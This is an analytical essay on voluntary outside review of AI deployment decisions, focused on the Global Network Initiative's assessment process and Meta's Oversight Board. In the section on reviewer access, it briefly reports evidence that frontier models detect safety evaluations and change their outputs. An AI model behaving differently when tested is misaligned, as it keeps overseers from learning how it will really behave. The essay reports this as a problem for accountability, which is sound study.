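# Voluntary Multi-Stakeholder Review of AI Developers' Deployment Decisions

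## What voluntary multi-stakeholder review is, and which decisions it would cover

In voluntary multi-stakeholder review, a company chooses to let outsiders examine its conduct, and groups such as civil society organisations, academics and investors share in judging it. The best-known body of this kind in the technology sector is the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which dates from 2008. Companies, civil society, academics and investors in GNI assess how technology firms handle government demands, meaning state orders or pressure to hand over data, restrict content, change a product or permit a use. An organisation accredited by GNI, called an assessor, examines each member company and reports to GNI.

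A company that does badly in a voluntary review may lose reputation or membership, but nobody can fine it. Such losses are consequences rather than penalties, which are sanctions that the law imposes, such as fines or bans. Much of the argument about voluntary review depends on this difference. A government that wants something from a company can usually threaten penalties, while reviewers can counter only with consequences.

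The argument has reached artificial intelligence because developers still decide most things for themselves, and public rules on frontier models (those at or near the highest capability at the time) are patchy. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, reported in August 2026 that the administration regularly prevented releases on criteria it had not specified, three states had laws on safety frameworks, and Congress was still weighing many bills. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold.

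### Four kinds of deployment decision

A deployment decision is a developer's choice to release, restrict, alter or withdraw an AI system, or to supply it to a given customer or country or for a given use. Splitting these choices into four kinds helps because a reviewer would need different evidence for each.

The most visible decision is whether and when to release a model. On 7 April 2026, the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It instead gave access to a group of large firms and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 9 June, it launched Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking and against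 questions on sensitive biology. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had judged no existing safeguards sufficient. Anyone reviewing either decision would mainly want technical evidence of what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold.

Which customers and uses to allow is a separate choice, even when the model is the same. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model. The general public gets Fable, with its safeguards on, while Mythos goes only to cyberdefenders and life scientists whom Anthropic has vetted. A reviewer could not learn from testing the model whether the vetting was fair or careful. Military customers are a harder case. Shoker argues in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*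 that the companies keep their policies on military use vague and change them often so that their leaders can preserve their options.

Developers also choose which countries to enter and on what terms. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) reported in February that OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates government. People familiar with the project said the developers would tune it to the local dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions, and one of them said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. On the same day, OpenAI set out its general policy in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). Under this policy, localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and where the law requires an omission,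 ChatGPT will tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI makes these two promises for products it offers directly to consumers, while its "red lines" against things like mass surveillance apply to every deployment. A version for a government's own use could therefore fall outside the promises about facts and disclosure, and a reviewer would need the contract to find out.

The last kind of decision is when to change or withdraw a system already in use. On the evening of the third day after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied that night by disabling both models for all customers, but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of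 a narrow way to bypass the safeguards. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department required licences for any transfer of the models, with financial and civil penalties for non-compliance. The government later lifted the controls.

### Five features that tell one kind of review from another

People use "independent review" for arrangements that have little in common. They differ in who sets the standard, who chooses and pays the reviewer, what the reviewer may see, whether the review comes before or after the decision, and what happens after a bad finding.

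A reviewer can find a breach only by checking decisions against a standard, and a company that wrote its own standard can rewrite it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic revised it in May 2025 in ways that outside observers described as a weakening, and no external body was in a position to object or demand reasons.

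Critics usually focus on who pays the reviewer, since a reviewer who hopes for next year's contract has a motive to be lenient. For deployment decisions, though, access may matter more. Customer contracts, country terms and government letters are confidential, and a reviewer who sees only the model won't learn about them. Rost points to evidence that frontier models detect safety evaluations with accuracy approaching 80% and adjust their outputs, so even an evaluator with a model's full internal parameters and training logs may not know how it will behave in use.

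A review before release can prevent harm, but it takes weeks, and Anthropic had only one evening in June. Reviewers working after release have all the facts but can change only the next decision. A developer that has published a model's weights (the parameters that let anyone run it) cannot withdraw the model.

The consequences of a bad finding range from none to a ban. Rost, drawing on the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, holds that accountability requires that others can observe a company's conduct, that a competent body can make the company justify it, and that this body can impose consequences. Many arrangements meet only the first requirement.

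The five features sort the common arrangements roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who chooses and pays the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | Timing | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer | The developer, using its own staff | Whatever managers allow | Usually before | The developer decides |
| Hired auditor | The developer, or an outside standard it adopts | The developer | What the contract allows | Either | A report, which the developer may or may not publish |
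| Multi-stakeholder board | Companies and outside groups together | The board accredits or appoints; companies usually pay | What the company has agreed to show | Usually after | Criticism, loss of membership, or a ruling that the company has promised to obey |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Members, with an agency checking the rules | The organisation, from members' fees | What the rules oblige members to show | Both | Discipline or expulsion, with the agency behind it |
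| Regulator | Legislators and officials | The state | What the law compels | Both | Fines, orders, bans |

Most AI developers began with self-assessment. Rost rates their voluntary commitments as failing on accountability because the companies design the standards, run the evaluations and decide what to do about the results. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement. Rost also wrote that no institution could compel a frontier developer to withdraw a deployment, but the June directive has made that claim out of date.

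Hiring an outsider changes less than it seems to if the company still controls the other features of the review. Outside auditors check a developer's safety controls, and outside evaluators test its models. Six companies promised to engage auditors when they signed the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, or White House accord, on 29 September 2026. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, each can choose its own auditor, and the auditor needs no government licence. Hired review is sometimes compulsory, though. As Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* explains, the EU's AI Act makes outside assessment a condition of market access for some high-risk systems. The British Standards Institution is preparing to assess high-risk biometric systems under the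 Act, and it already offers to test chatbots and similar applications for any company that wants evidence to show its buyers. One firm can thus sell a voluntary review of one product and a compulsory review of another, and the two differ only in the last column of the table.

With a multi-stakeholder board, the company no longer controls the standard alone. GNI is one version of this. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on the company's content decisions, is a stronger version because Meta has agreed in advance to carry out certain rulings.

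A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The Cato Institute describes a model in which industry participants write the rules, inspect firms, investigate, and discipline or expel members, while the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews the rules and keeps authority over consequential decisions. People tend to leave out government supervision when they apply the idea to AI, though it is part of the definition. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies were planning a body modelled on FINRA. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA works only because the Commission oversees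 it, and that the planned authority has no equivalent overseer. Without one, it would be an industry standards body rather than a self-regulatory organisation.

A regulator does not need the company's consent. In November 2026, Australia announced that it would legislate standards for every frontier AI company operating there, with independent model evaluation, rapid incident reporting and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet settled the thresholds, the size of the penalties or the start date. Some developers also want a regulator. In June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), Anthropic proposed a testing regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft.

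### Why several governments make the problem harder

The choice between these arrangements depends on more than cost and competence, because a frontier developer answers to the state where it has its headquarters, the states where it has staff, and every state where it sells. The US directive of June affected users in all countries, and Australia's standards would apply to companies based in America.

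Governments can also put pressure on AI developers without passing laws. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (October 2025) sorts interventions into five types: hard governance, soft governance, investment, procurement and informal influence. For example, a ministry that is also a large customer, or whose sovereign fund owns shares, can ask for changes to a product.

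A conflict of laws arises when obeying one country's law means breaking another's, or breaking international human rights standards. The second kind is probably more common for AI developers, and it is easy to miss because it can occur without any court being involved. Suppose a state prohibits material that promotes gay rights, and a chatbot there declines to discuss the subject. The developer has obeyed local law, and its home country's law very likely doesn't cover the matter, so neither government will ask whether the developer has respected freedom of expression.

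Some governments want AI suppliers to permit "all lawful use", meaning anything the customer's own law allows. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* argues that a company which accepts this standard in the United States weakens its ability to resist demands elsewhere, including in countries whose laws are incompatible with human rights standards. Once it has accepted legality as sufficient for one government, it will struggle to refuse another's lawful requests. Companies also worry about the foreign laws that bind their customers. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justified tighter limits on Chinese-controlled customers by pointing to legal requirements that can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

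The strongest case that voluntary review can do something national law cannot is that a company can accept one standard for its conduct everywhere. GNI proposes international human rights law, a shared set of norms for judging what governments do, as that standard. Of the four kinds of decision, these norms bear directly on country terms and on many questions about customers and uses. They help much less in deciding whether a model that can break into computer networks is ready for release, and GNI's brief concentrates on expression, privacy and non-discrimination. Voluntary reviewers also cannot lift a binding order.

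### How a review without penalties could still constrain a company

There are at least six routes, and they differ in who has to act.

The most basic route is information. Reviewers may reveal facts that outsiders lacked, such as the terms of a military contract, and legislators, journalists or courts can then use them. This can even lead to a penalty. The Cato Institute notes a suggestion that the US Federal Trade Commission could punish companies for breaking their public promises.

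Reputational pressure comes from customers and the press. The British Standards Institution cites research in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them, though the Institution sells validation and so has an interest in the figure. Albergotti thinks bad press is the immediate risk for a company that censors its chatbot abroad.

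Peer pressure can work without publicity because companies in the same body see some of each other's records, and each has a reason to object if a rival gains by dropping a safeguard that the others still maintain. But Rost argues that when one developer weakens its standards, the market gives others an incentive to follow.

The harm from losing membership depends on what membership is worth. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a business. A company that leaves a voluntary body loses a credential and perhaps contact with the other members.

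Investors can act on a finding by selling their shares, voting them, or questioning the company at a difficult time. Some investors are GNI members. Biometric Update reports that buyers, investors and insurers increasingly want third-party evidence about AI products.

Staff can refuse work, speak out or leave, and frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. Rost observes that no accountability mechanism took effect when OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" safety team in 2024 and senior safety researchers left. A review body would at least have given those researchers a place to complain, and given the staff who stayed a finding to cite in their arguments.

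Most of these routes depend on people outside the review learning what the reviewers found. A body that keeps its findings confidential can rely only on peer pressure and the threat of expulsion.

### Four positions

Supporters of review without penalties hold that regular examination by a mixed group of outsiders can change what companies do, including across borders, when reputation and membership are at stake. Advocates of an independent board think examination is too weak unless the company promises in advance to obey the board's rulings. Those who favour industry standards want developers to agree on common technical rules and hire outside auditors to check compliance. Proponents of mandatory law argue that a developer will reliably accept an expensive restriction only from a state that can fine it or stop the release.

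## The case for review without penalties: the Global Network Initiative

GNI began as a response to events in China. In 2004 the journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send a foreign website details of an official order on how the press should treat the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo's business in China gave investigators data about the account holder at their request, and in 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison. Members of the US Congress questioned Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and Cisco about their conduct in China at a hearing in 2006. At another hearing in 2007, Tom Lantos, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called Yahoo's leaders moral pygmies.

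Yahoo had obeyed a demand that was lawful in China, and no American law forbade the disclosure. Some members of Congress wanted a law against such disclosures. Meanwhile, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were negotiating their own standard with human rights groups, academics and investors, and together they launched GNI in 2008.

A member company promises to follow GNI's Principles on Freedom of Expression and Privacy, which rest on international human rights law. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024), the manual for assessors, a company should have procedures for making governments follow their own laws, asking them to put a demand and its legal basis in writing, reading the demand narrowly and keeping records. In appropriate cases it should go to court. A company that does all of this can still hand over the data a government demands, because members do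 not promise to refuse governments.

### What its defenders claim for it

The main argument for GNI's approach is that assessors see documents that companies keep from the public, partly because the assessors cannot fine anyone. A company that describes a doubtful decision to a regulator may be giving evidence against itself, so its lawyers will want it to say as little as possible. In the toolkit's foreword, GNI's executive director, Jason Pielemeier, lists the sharing of non-public and often sensitive information between different groups as one of the mechanism's strengths.

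This goes too far as a general claim about regulators. Bank supervisors read confidential records every day, because the law requires banks to produce them and supervisors to keep them secret. The argument is much stronger for reviews of how companies respond to government demands, since every regulator belongs to a government that makes such demands. Yahoo, for example, could hardly have relied on the Chinese authorities to judge whether it had resisted the Chinese police firmly enough.

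Defenders also value what members learn from each other. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes a call on which platforms, telecoms companies, academics and civil society groups discussed state demands on AI companies. One topic was a US case in which investigators tried to unmask a ChatGPT user from prompts the user had shown an undercover officer. The request was narrow and helped solve a child safety case, but police elsewhere could use the same technique to find everyone who had asked a chatbot about a banned subject. A technologist on the call pointed out that governments can only get what a company has kept and can link to a user. A developer that hears this while still designing a product can decide not to keep the data.

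GNI's board judges whether each member is making a "good faith effort" to put the principles into practice and is getting better at it. A member that merely repeats its last performance should, in theory, do worse at the next assessment, whereas a legal minimum stays the same until legislators change it. Assessors must also report what the company did about earlier recommendations. In *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the board's vice chair, Usama Khilji, calls the organisation's readiness to evolve its biggest strength.

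Membership may also help a company that does not want to confront a government alone. In 2025, GNI had 125 members and coordinated responses to state-ordered network shutdowns in Gaza, Iran, Nepal and Tanzania.

GNI's leaders do not offer this as a replacement for law. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) examines what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have recently asked of governments. It finds a variety of proposals without clear rules, and calls for public governance that includes more people.

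### How an assessment works

A year after joining, a company assesses itself by answering the assessment questions and presents its answers to the board, which uses them for information only. Independent assessments then follow every two to three years.

GNI's Accountability Committee, which includes both company and non-company members, decides which organisations may act as assessors. An applicant pays a fee, submits the CVs of the people who will do the work, and attests that it is independent and competent. It signs a master agreement with GNI, its staff attend GNI's training, and it must normally renew its accreditation every two years.

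The company picks any assessor from this pool, negotiates the fee and pays it. Their contract can impose stricter confidentiality on the assessor than GNI's own agreement does. If a GNI member or senior staff member raises a new doubt about the assessor's independence, the board settles it by a simple majority.

The work has two parts. The process review covers the company's systems and policies: who in senior management is responsible, how the company spots risks before it launches a product or enters a country, what it does when a government won't put a demand in writing, and what it tells users. Most answers are short. GNI suggests 50 words on how the company's board oversees the subject, but 500 on how the company identifies risks across all its products, countries and partnerships. The company may draft most answers, which the assessor checks by asking questions and requesting further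 evidence. Only the assessor can write the opening section, on scope and access, and the closing section, on concerns and recommendations.

The case studies, typically eight, show whether the company followed its policies in practice. GNI suggests that four deal with particular government demands, two on expression and two on privacy, and strongly suggests that at least two more deal with due diligence. The set should include cases where the company refused demands or challenged them in court, as well as cases where it complied.

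Civil society members, academics and investors have a say in which cases are assessed. A working group drawn from them lists cases for each company, updates the list every six months while assessments are approaching, and discusses it with the company and the assessor on a call. The company also suggests cases, then agrees on the final set with the assessor. The working group cannot force a case in, but the assessor has to list each rejected suggestion in the report and explain the rejection, so the people who will judge the company know what it preferred not to discuss. GNI also discourages choosing cases on which the company cannot give enough detail, which is sensible but probably keeps out some of the most secret demands.

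The company reads the report twice before anyone else sees it. It can correct errors, suggest revisions and have confidential information removed, and the assessor may include non-public information only with the company's express permission. In return, the assessor must state whether it had enough access, and must comment if withheld information materially affected the work. GNI's outside lawyers then check the text for antitrust problems, because the company's competitors will be among its readers.

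Those readers form a task force of the Accountability Committee. They have three weeks to read the report on a secure portal, where they cannot download or print it, and then meet the company and its assessor for at least an hour. They can question both, but the assessor may not go beyond the report, and they may not try to draw out anything confidential.

The task force then votes, without the company under assessment. The Global Network Initiative's template shows twelve voters: six from companies, three from civil society organisations, two academics and one investor. A determination needs eight votes, including at least half of each group, so two civil society members, or the investor alone, could block a favourable finding. An unfavourable finding looks harder to reach. The wording implies that it needs the same majority, in which case at least three of the six company representatives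 would have to support it even if all six outsiders did.

GNI's board takes the final decision at one of its quarterly meetings. It can accept a favourable finding as it stands. When the task force has found against a company, the company can attend the meeting and join the discussion.

The public gets much less to read than the task force. GNI's annual report gives the board's determination for each company, a summary of progress, and lessons from the assessments as a whole. Each company can keep any non-public information about itself out of that report. Companies should also publish their own accounts within six months, in whatever format they choose, but GNI asks them not to use words such as "compliance" or "pass".

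### What follows a poor finding

Appendix III of the toolkit sets out two steps. When an assessor's final report identifies a compliance problem, the company writes a corrective action plan with measures and a timeline, carries it out, and reports to GNI's executive director at set intervals. If the company is out of compliance, no longer meets the conditions for taking part, or fails to correct a known problem, the board may place it under special review. The review lasts 120 days, during which the company must do whatever is necessary to comply. The board can end it early if the company complies, or extend it for as long as the company needs.

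The appendix, which reproduces extracts from GNI's charter and accountability framework, describes no third step in which the board expels a company that has failed its special review. It also does not require GNI to announce that a special review has begun. Loss of membership, which people usually have in mind when they say a voluntary body can enforce its rules, is at most a background possibility in this procedure. A company that did badly would face months of closer attention from people who have agreed to confidentiality, and perhaps one unfavourable line in an annual report.

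This arrangement relies almost entirely on peer pressure. Investors on the task force could form a view of the company, but they could not explain it to other shareholders because the report stays confidential. Journalists and legislators would see only the determination.

### What the assessments have found

In April 2012 the Global Network Initiative (2012) announced that it had finished its first independent assessment of the founding companies' policies and procedures. Case studies came next, and according to the 2014 public report, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were all in compliance with the principles. The second round, in 2015 and 2016, covered Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo. The board found all five compliant, which the Global Network Initiative (2016) explained as making good faith efforts to implement the principles and to improve.

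Several telecoms companies then joined. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles* lists eleven companies in the 2018/2019 round, including Nokia, Orange, Telefónica and Vodafone. Eleven companies also went through the fourth round. The Global Network Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2024) dates the public report on that round to October 2023.

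Six companies completed assessments in 2025: Google, Meta, Verizon, the South African telecoms group MTN, the Wikimedia Foundation and Zoom. The Global Network Initiative's *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (2026) includes recommendations for the three companies that were new to the process.

| Company | What GNI commended | What GNI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Systematic handling of government requests | Set up a dedicated human rights function under senior direction |
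| MTN | A practical handbook on digital human rights | Simplify the handbook and adapt it for regional staff who are not experts |
| Wikimedia Foundation | A decentralised, community-run model that upholds the principles | Write standard procedures for responding to demands from different governments |

The same part of the summary describes how far Google, Meta and Verizon have built the principles into their structures. At Meta, for instance, the president of global affairs and the chief legal officer jointly oversee human rights matters and can escalate them to the chief executive. At Verizon, lawyers in a human rights programme review high-risk demands.

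All three recommendations are sound, but they concern how the companies are organised. They do not show whether Zoom gave a government data that it should have withheld, or whether MTN cut off a network when it could have refused. A human rights office may well change such decisions, but its existence does not prove that it does.

GNI has reported 36 company assessments in its five rounds and has never announced that a company fell short. The companies that volunteer may be the ones that already take human rights seriously. Assessors may also get problems fixed before anyone votes, which is how defenders would want the process to work. But "good faith effort" may be a standard that any company with a human rights team can meet. People outside GNI can't tell which explanation is right because they have never seen an assessment report.

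Three of the large AI developers take part. Google and Meta were in the 2025 group, and GNI lists Microsoft among the companies assessed in 2026. GNI has not named OpenAI or Anthropic for either year, but a very recent member would not be listed yet because it would still be preparing its self-assessment.

### The criticisms, and how far GNI has answered them

Academic opinion on GNI's design has been fairly favourable. In *Industry-Specific Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives That Govern Corporate Human Rights Standards*, Baumann-Pauly, Nolan and colleagues (2015) compared how GNI and the Fair Labor Association, which does a similar job for clothing and footwear brands, were formed, how they define and enforce their standards, and how they try to ensure accountability. They argue that single-industry bodies that govern companies' behaviour have great potential to develop legitimacy. Their co-authors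 were Auret van Heerden, who had run the Fair Labor Association, and Michael Samway, who had worked on GNI's creation as a lawyer at Yahoo.

Potential legitimacy is a modest claim, and GNI's assessments are also harder for outsiders to verify than the Fair Labor Association's. The association's monitors visit the factories that supply its members, and it publishes reports on individual factories. An outsider can read what a monitor found at one site and, with some effort, go and check. GNI's assessors study decisions inside a company, so nobody outside can repeat the inspection.

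*Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*, by the digital rights group Access Now, praised the exercise as innovative but also gave the fullest early criticism of it. The group objected that the companies had proposed the case studies themselves, from a set that only they knew. It also objected that the assessors (KPMG, PricewaterhouseCoopers and the law firm Foley Hoag) had struggled to get all the information they needed, partly because the law forbade disclosure and partly because companies claimed legal privilege or trade secrets. Finally, it noted that GNI had not published recommendations for each company, and that it was unclear what sanctions a company would face for ignoring them.

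GNI has dealt with the complaint about case selection reasonably well. Outside members now write the guidance on cases and propose specific ones, and the assessor must explain why any proposed case is left out. The *GNI Annual Report 2024* says that GNI has also opened the assessment process, once limited to board members, to the whole Accountability Committee.

Publication has improved less. GNI now attaches some recommendations to named companies, as Access Now asked, but the facts of each company's cases stay private. GNI treats confidentiality as a condition of access, and under the toolkit companies may withhold information even from the assessor on grounds of legal bars, privilege, users' privacy, contracts or competition. These are fair reasons to keep a user's file or a trade secret out of the report. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the number of the working group's proposed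 cases that a company turned down, which GNI could publish without revealing anything about the cases.

The company also retains control over the report's text. It chooses and pays the assessor, may draft most of the report and can remove material from it. GNI holds the assessor responsible for every word and requires them to report any lack of access. These safeguards depend on reviewers being willing to act when an assessor reports inadequate access, and even willing reviewers cannot recover information that is legally secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a founding civil society member, resigned in 2013 over this kind of government secrecy.

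GNI judges companies on effort rather than results. This is the hardest objection to its reviews, but there is a good reason for the approach. When a government demands a user's data, the government causes most of the harm, and a company that fights the demand in court and loses has behaved better than one that was never asked. If reviews considered only outcomes, companies would be penalized for operating in difficult countries and would have a reason to leave, which may be worse for users there. The toolkit also requires the board to allow for differences in size, business model and market.

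Reviewers could still ask for evidence of results as well as good intentions. The case study instructions already require companies to say whether they avoided or reduced the effect of a demand. GNI could collect these answers over several cycles and publish how often members narrowed a demand, refused it, or complied in full. The figures could help show whether members' efforts lead to results.

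### Which parts would carry over to an AI release

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has begun to apply its principles to AI, and an annex to its 2025 policy brief interprets them for the whole supply chain, including vendors of data and hardware. Under the annex, a company offering an AI service should continuously assess risks to expression and privacy, publish where possible how it will respond to government interventions, and tell users which laws and policies are the basis for those interventions. GNI assessments should include AI services "where relevant". The 2025 assessments touched on AI, and Zoom, for example, uses privacy impact assessments for its AI features.

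The existing procedure fits decisions about countries and government customers well. For example, OpenAI has reportedly worked on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. An assessor could ask whether OpenAI carried out a human rights impact assessment beforehand, who approved the terms, and whether the government put its speech restrictions in writing. With OpenAI's consent, the assessor could also read the contract, which journalists and model testers are unlikely to see. Outside members could propose the project as a case study, and OpenAI would have to agree or let the assessor record its refusal.

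The June directive against Anthropic's models would also be a good case to review. GNI asks whether a company requests clear written communications from governments showing the legal basis for a demand, and Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem. Reviewers could also have examined whether Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone.

GNI's assessors are less suited to reviewing release decisions that depend on dangerous capabilities. GNI wants assessors with experience of human rights compliance and assurance, and few of them will know how to judge whether a safeguard against hacking can be bypassed. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Event Resources* (2026), GNI devoted its annual learning forum in November 2026 to linking the "AI safety" and "AI and human rights" communities, which it finds too often work separately.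 Discrimination by a biased model also lies outside the GNI principles, although the policy brief suggests that companies should ideally consider it.

The standard would need to change too. Judging a company by its effort makes sense when a government is the main cause of the harm. When a developer releases a model that helps people break into hospitals, its own product is the cause, and the victims are no better off because it tried hard to build good safeguards. Reviewers of such releases have to assess whether the safeguards work.

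Having competitors among the reviewers is a further difficulty. Half the voters on a GNI task force come from companies, and a frontier developer would be reluctant to show its rivals unreleased test results or details of its safeguards. GNI's present rules would let the developer withhold this information as trade secrets.

The greatest mismatch is in timing. For companies assessed in the first half of 2025, the reporting period ran from April 2022 to December 2024, so it began before ChatGPT existed. The Global Network Initiative released the results on 4 November 2026, almost two years after the latest decisions in that period and more than four and a half years after the earliest. An assessment on GNI's schedule might cover everything Anthropic released in 2026, from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, in a single case study in 2028.

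Slow review still has some use because a developer makes many releases under the same procedures, so an assessor who finds a weakness in them can improve later decisions. But the advice helps only if those procedures are still in use when it arrives, and developers often rewrite their safety frameworks.

AI agents, which act for users by operating other software, make the problem worse because their risks can grow after release without any new decision by the developer. *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026) reports on a call prompted by questions from GNI's fifth round of assessments. Speakers discussed research in which language models inferred personal details such as income and location from anonymised Reddit profiles with up to 85% accuracy. An agent with memory can collect such inferences over months and act on them. Yang concludes that a single assessment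 cannot capture this kind of risk, and cites the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's view that due diligence has to continue throughout a system's life.

GNI already has one tool that is fast enough, at least in principle. Since the fifth round, a company can bring a current and difficult case to the Accountability Committee as a tabletop exercise, well before its formal assessment, and get advice while it is still useful. An AI developer could do this before it signs a government contract or enters a country. However, the exercise is optional, so the companies that most need a warning can choose not to take part, and it ends in a written summary rather than a vote.

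Joining also takes time. The Global Network Initiative's *News & Media Releases* page records that AppLogic Networks became a member in November 2026 after a year as an observer. A developer that took the same path from January 2027 would become a member in 2028 and assess itself in 2029, and an independent assessor would examine its decisions only after that.

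## The case for an independent board with binding rulings: Meta's Oversight Board

A company can do badly in a GNI assessment and still do as it likes afterwards. Some supporters of voluntary oversight think this arrangement is too weak, and would accept it only if the company promised in advance to obey some of its reviewers' decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, has raised a similar worry about outside testing of AI models. She says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

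The most detailed proposals come from members of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that AI needs legislation, but that by the time legislators respond to the current generation of technology, companies will have moved on to the next. They want independent bodies that can decide specific cases in the meantime. They are promoting their own institution's model, but they also know its shortcomings first-hand.

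### How the Board works

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the Board in 2018, when it was facing criticism over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and over hate speech on its platform during the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Board took its first cases in October 2020 and had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026).

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back committed money if it dislikes a ruling. Members serve fixed terms. Meta chose many of the first members, but the Board now recruits its own.

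Users who disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the Board, which hears only a tiny fraction of these appeals. Meta can also refer cases and ask for advisory opinions on its policies. In each case, the Board asks whether Meta followed its own published rules and whether those rules respect international human rights law. In the interview *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Yoshino compares this to judicial review, with Meta's rules in place of statutes.

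The Board's rulings bind Meta only on whether the content stays up. The Board can also make recommendations about policy, enforcement or transparency, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may refuse. Only Meta's own commitment makes the rulings binding, and the Board's charter excuses Meta from carrying one out if doing so could violate the law.

During its first year, the Board noted only whether Meta said it would follow a recommendation. It set up an Implementation Committee in July 2021 and hired staff to check whether Meta did so. As Shiffman, Miller and colleagues explain in *Burden of Proof*, a paper on the Board's tracking, each recommendation now comes with a measure of what would count as carrying it out, and Meta has to supply the evidence. The Board sorts the results into seven categories, described in its *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, and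 publishes them in a tracker.

### What Meta has done with rulings and recommendations

The Board has issued more than 200 decisions, and Yoshino says Meta has obeyed every ruling to remove or restore a post. The hardest test was probably a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta had left the video up, and in 2023 the Board ordered its removal. Yoshino recalls that members feared Hun Sen would throw Facebook out of the country, but Meta complied. Cambodia barred the Board's members from entering but did not block Facebook. This suggests that when an independent board makes a decision, a government may direct its anger at the board instead of the company. The Board had also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months, but Meta was free to refuse that recommendation and did.

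Most rulings are much less of a burden for Meta. Yoshino concedes that many of them correct obvious mistakes, and thinks the board's non-binding recommendations have had more influence. This is a problem for the argument that oversight must be binding. Meta may take the recommendations seriously because they come from a body it has to obey on other matters, but nobody can test this without a similar board that only gives advice.

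Yoshino and Lemos report that, by the Oversight Board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. People often omit "in whole or in part". The Board's five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, gives the figure as the share that Meta "has implemented".

Much depends on what "in part" means. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a public table, defines it as agreeing with the overall aim and doing work "related to the board's guidance", which could be quite far from what the Board asked for. The table lists 24 recommendations that Meta answered between January and early August 2026:

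| Meta's latest position | Number of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Implementing fully | 4 |
| Implementing in part | 11 |
| Work Meta already does | 4 |
| Assessing feasibility | 3 |
| No further action | 2 |

An analyst could put the adoption rate for these at 17%, 63% or 79%, depending on whether partial adoption and existing work count.

Shiffman and colleagues applied a stricter test. Among recommendations closed by December 2023, the Board could verify from published information that Meta had fully carried out 26% and partly carried out another 15%. Meta said it had done, or was already doing, a further 29%, but published no proof. It had declined, ignored or reframed the remaining 30%. Requiring published evidence therefore lowers the share carried out at least partly from about 70% to 41%, though these figures will have changed since.

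The Board could measure the effects of some recommendations. After Meta agreed to allow the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which it had treated as a death threat, Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same group of accounts. In another change, Meta now tells nearly all affected users when it restricts their content for breaking local law after a formal government report, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

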